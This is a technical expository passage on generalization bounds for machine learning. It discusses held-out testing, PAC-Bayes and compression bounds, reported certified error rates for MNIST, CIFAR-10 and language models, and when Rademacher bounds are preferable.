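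Researchers writing in 2025 and 2026 accept the classical bounds as correct but question what they explain. Zhao calls them valid but potentially loose for models that fit their data exactly, and *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) adds that they may not match the observed effect of sample size. Ebtekar and colleagues list negative and positive results and consider it unclear whether such bounds explain practical networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the theory's conditions fail for these networks. They also criticise the common alternative explanation, that training prefers simple solutions, because no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual classifier to low true error.

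A bound on the gap can be informative even when noise keeps the gap large. If noise makes the lowest possible error q, a classifier with no training errors has a gap of at least q, however large the sample. Sterkenburg and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that any bound on the gap must be vacuous. If q is 10%, a bound of 12% would show that the classifier is nearly optimal. But the constants in such a bound must be almost tight, because losing a factor of 2 would turn 10% into 20%.

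### Testing on held-out data

A user who only wants to know the error of one trained classifier can test it on examples kept out of training. With 2,000 such examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.027 at δ = 0.05. For thresholds trained on 10,000 examples, Koltchinskii's version of the empirical-complexity bound adds 0.053, and the expected-complexity bound adds 0.028. For this very simple class, the expected-complexity bound is about as tight as the held-out test. For a neural network, the test margin is still 0.027, but the Rademacher bound exceeds 1.

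The exact binomial limit improves on Hoeffding's inequality when the error is small. It is the largest error rate at which the probability of making the observed number of mistakes or fewer is at least δ. With 100 mistakes in 2,000 examples, it gives about 5.9%, compared with 7.7% from Hoeffding's inequality.

The test examples must not influence the choice of classifier. Zhang and colleagues note that using the test set to choose when to stop training would require a second test set. If the user fixes 100 candidates in advance and picks one by its test error, the margin for 2,000 examples rises to 0.044. If each new candidate depends on earlier test results, dividing δ by the number of candidates tried is not enough, because the candidates were not fixed in advance.

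### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a randomised classifier, which draws h from a distribution Q for each prediction. The user chooses a prior distribution P over classifiers before seeing the data, and training may then choose any Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)),

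where R(Q) and R̂(Q) are average errors under Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. If Q is P restricted to a region that holds 1/148 of its probability, the divergence is ln 148, or about 5. At m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is then 0.026. The size of the class does not appear, only how far training moved within it.

A sharper form, which *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) states before deriving this one, is

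kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m,

with kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). For a training error of 1% and a divergence of 5, it limits the true error to 1.6%, compared with 3.6% from the square-root form. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, give explicit formulas for this limit and a way to train a network to minimise it.

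Compression bounds extend the idea of giving each classifier a binary code. If the trained network is compressed to b bits, the added term is roughly √(b ln 2/(2m)). The guarantee covers only the compressed network.

Bazinet and colleagues extend such guarantees to the original network. They bound the error of a surrogate by compression, PAC-Bayes or testing, then add an upper limit on how often the surrogate and the original disagree, estimated from unlabelled examples not used to train the original. The percentages below hold with 99% confidence, for a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

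| How they bounded the surrogate | Surrogate, MNIST | Original, MNIST | Surrogate, CIFAR-10 | Original, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 2.45% | 3.45% | 20.15% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes | 2.28% | 4.83% | 14.04% | 28.13% |
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | – | 1.79% | – | 17.36% |
| Measured test error of the original | – | 0.50% | – | 5.84% |

The smallest limits for the original networks come from what is essentially a held-out test. The original network can still train on the labelled examples used to test the surrogate, so only the unlabelled examples are unavailable for training.

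The other two methods also resemble a test, despite their names. Before fixing the PAC-Bayes prior, Bazinet and colleagues trained the network on 20% of the MNIST training data, or on 60% to 70% of the CIFAR-10 data. The final divergence on CIFAR-10 was only 1.62, so the remaining data barely changed the classifier and mostly served to check it. The compressed updates took about 40 bytes or less, and on CIFAR-10 they improved the network only slightly, if at all. This pretraining is legitimate, but the bounds then explain little about how the network learned.

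*Position* (2025) makes a related criticism of the compression bounds that Lotfi and colleagues published in 2022. Most of the bound's value came from the errors that compression introduced, and the complexity term hardly changed with the size of the training set. Such a bound can certify a compressed network without explaining why the original works.

The bounds for language models are informative but loose. Bazinet and colleagues obtained error bounds below 50% for DistilBERT and GPT-2 when classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. For a smoother loss with a maximum of 0.18, the bounds were 0.059 and 0.152, while the measured losses were 0.012 and 0.010. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss in predicting text, measured in bits.

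| Model | Measured loss | Bound, calibration size 32,000 | Bound, calibration size 200,000 | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.37 | 20.11 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.43 at size 200,000 | 15.42 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

Even with the larger calibration set, the GPT-2 bound is twice the measured loss and less than one bit better than guessing.

Another approach, used in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), keeps the model's weights fixed, so the bound accounts only for the choice of prompt. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about e²¹⁶ prompts of 20 tokens. If the prior gives them all equal probability, the bound adds 0.33 to the training error at m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. A prior that gave the chosen prompt a probability of e⁻⁴⁰ would reduce the added term to 0.15, which is why the paper looks for more informative priors. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement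 Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) seeks informative bounds for models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### When to use a Rademacher bound

A Rademacher bound allows every labelled example to be used both to train the classifier and to certify its error. For thresholds, a held-out test gives a smaller margin than the expected-complexity bound once the test set contains more than about 19% of the labelled data. The training-sample bound is the better choice if the class is simple and training on a fifth fewer examples would make the classifier noticeably less accurate.

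The bound is also useful when people keep changing which classifier they use from a class. Suppose a hospital has a neural network, trained on other data, that gives each scan a risk score. The network's class is far too rich for a Rademacher bound, but once the score is fixed, only the cutoff remains to be chosen, and the possible cutoffs form a class of thresholds. With 10,000 new labelled scans, the same margin of 0.028 covers every cutoff at once. Staff can therefore move the cutoff as often as they like, provided the scans continue to come from the same distribution. With 2,000 test scans, the margin for comparing just two cutoffs chosen in advance is already 0.030.

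Theorists can use complexity bounds to compare classes before anyone collects data, for example to find out how many examples a margin condition or an extra feature would save. These comparisons cover only the gap between training error and true error. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the limitation with arithmetic modulo 19. One class contains the 361 functions a₁x + a₀, and another the 361 functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class contains a function that equals x at the three points 4, 8 and 11, but at x = 0 the linear function gives 0 and the cubic gives 9. If someone fixes both classes in advance, the finite-class bound adds the same margin to each, so the choice between them has to depend on other knowledge about the problem.
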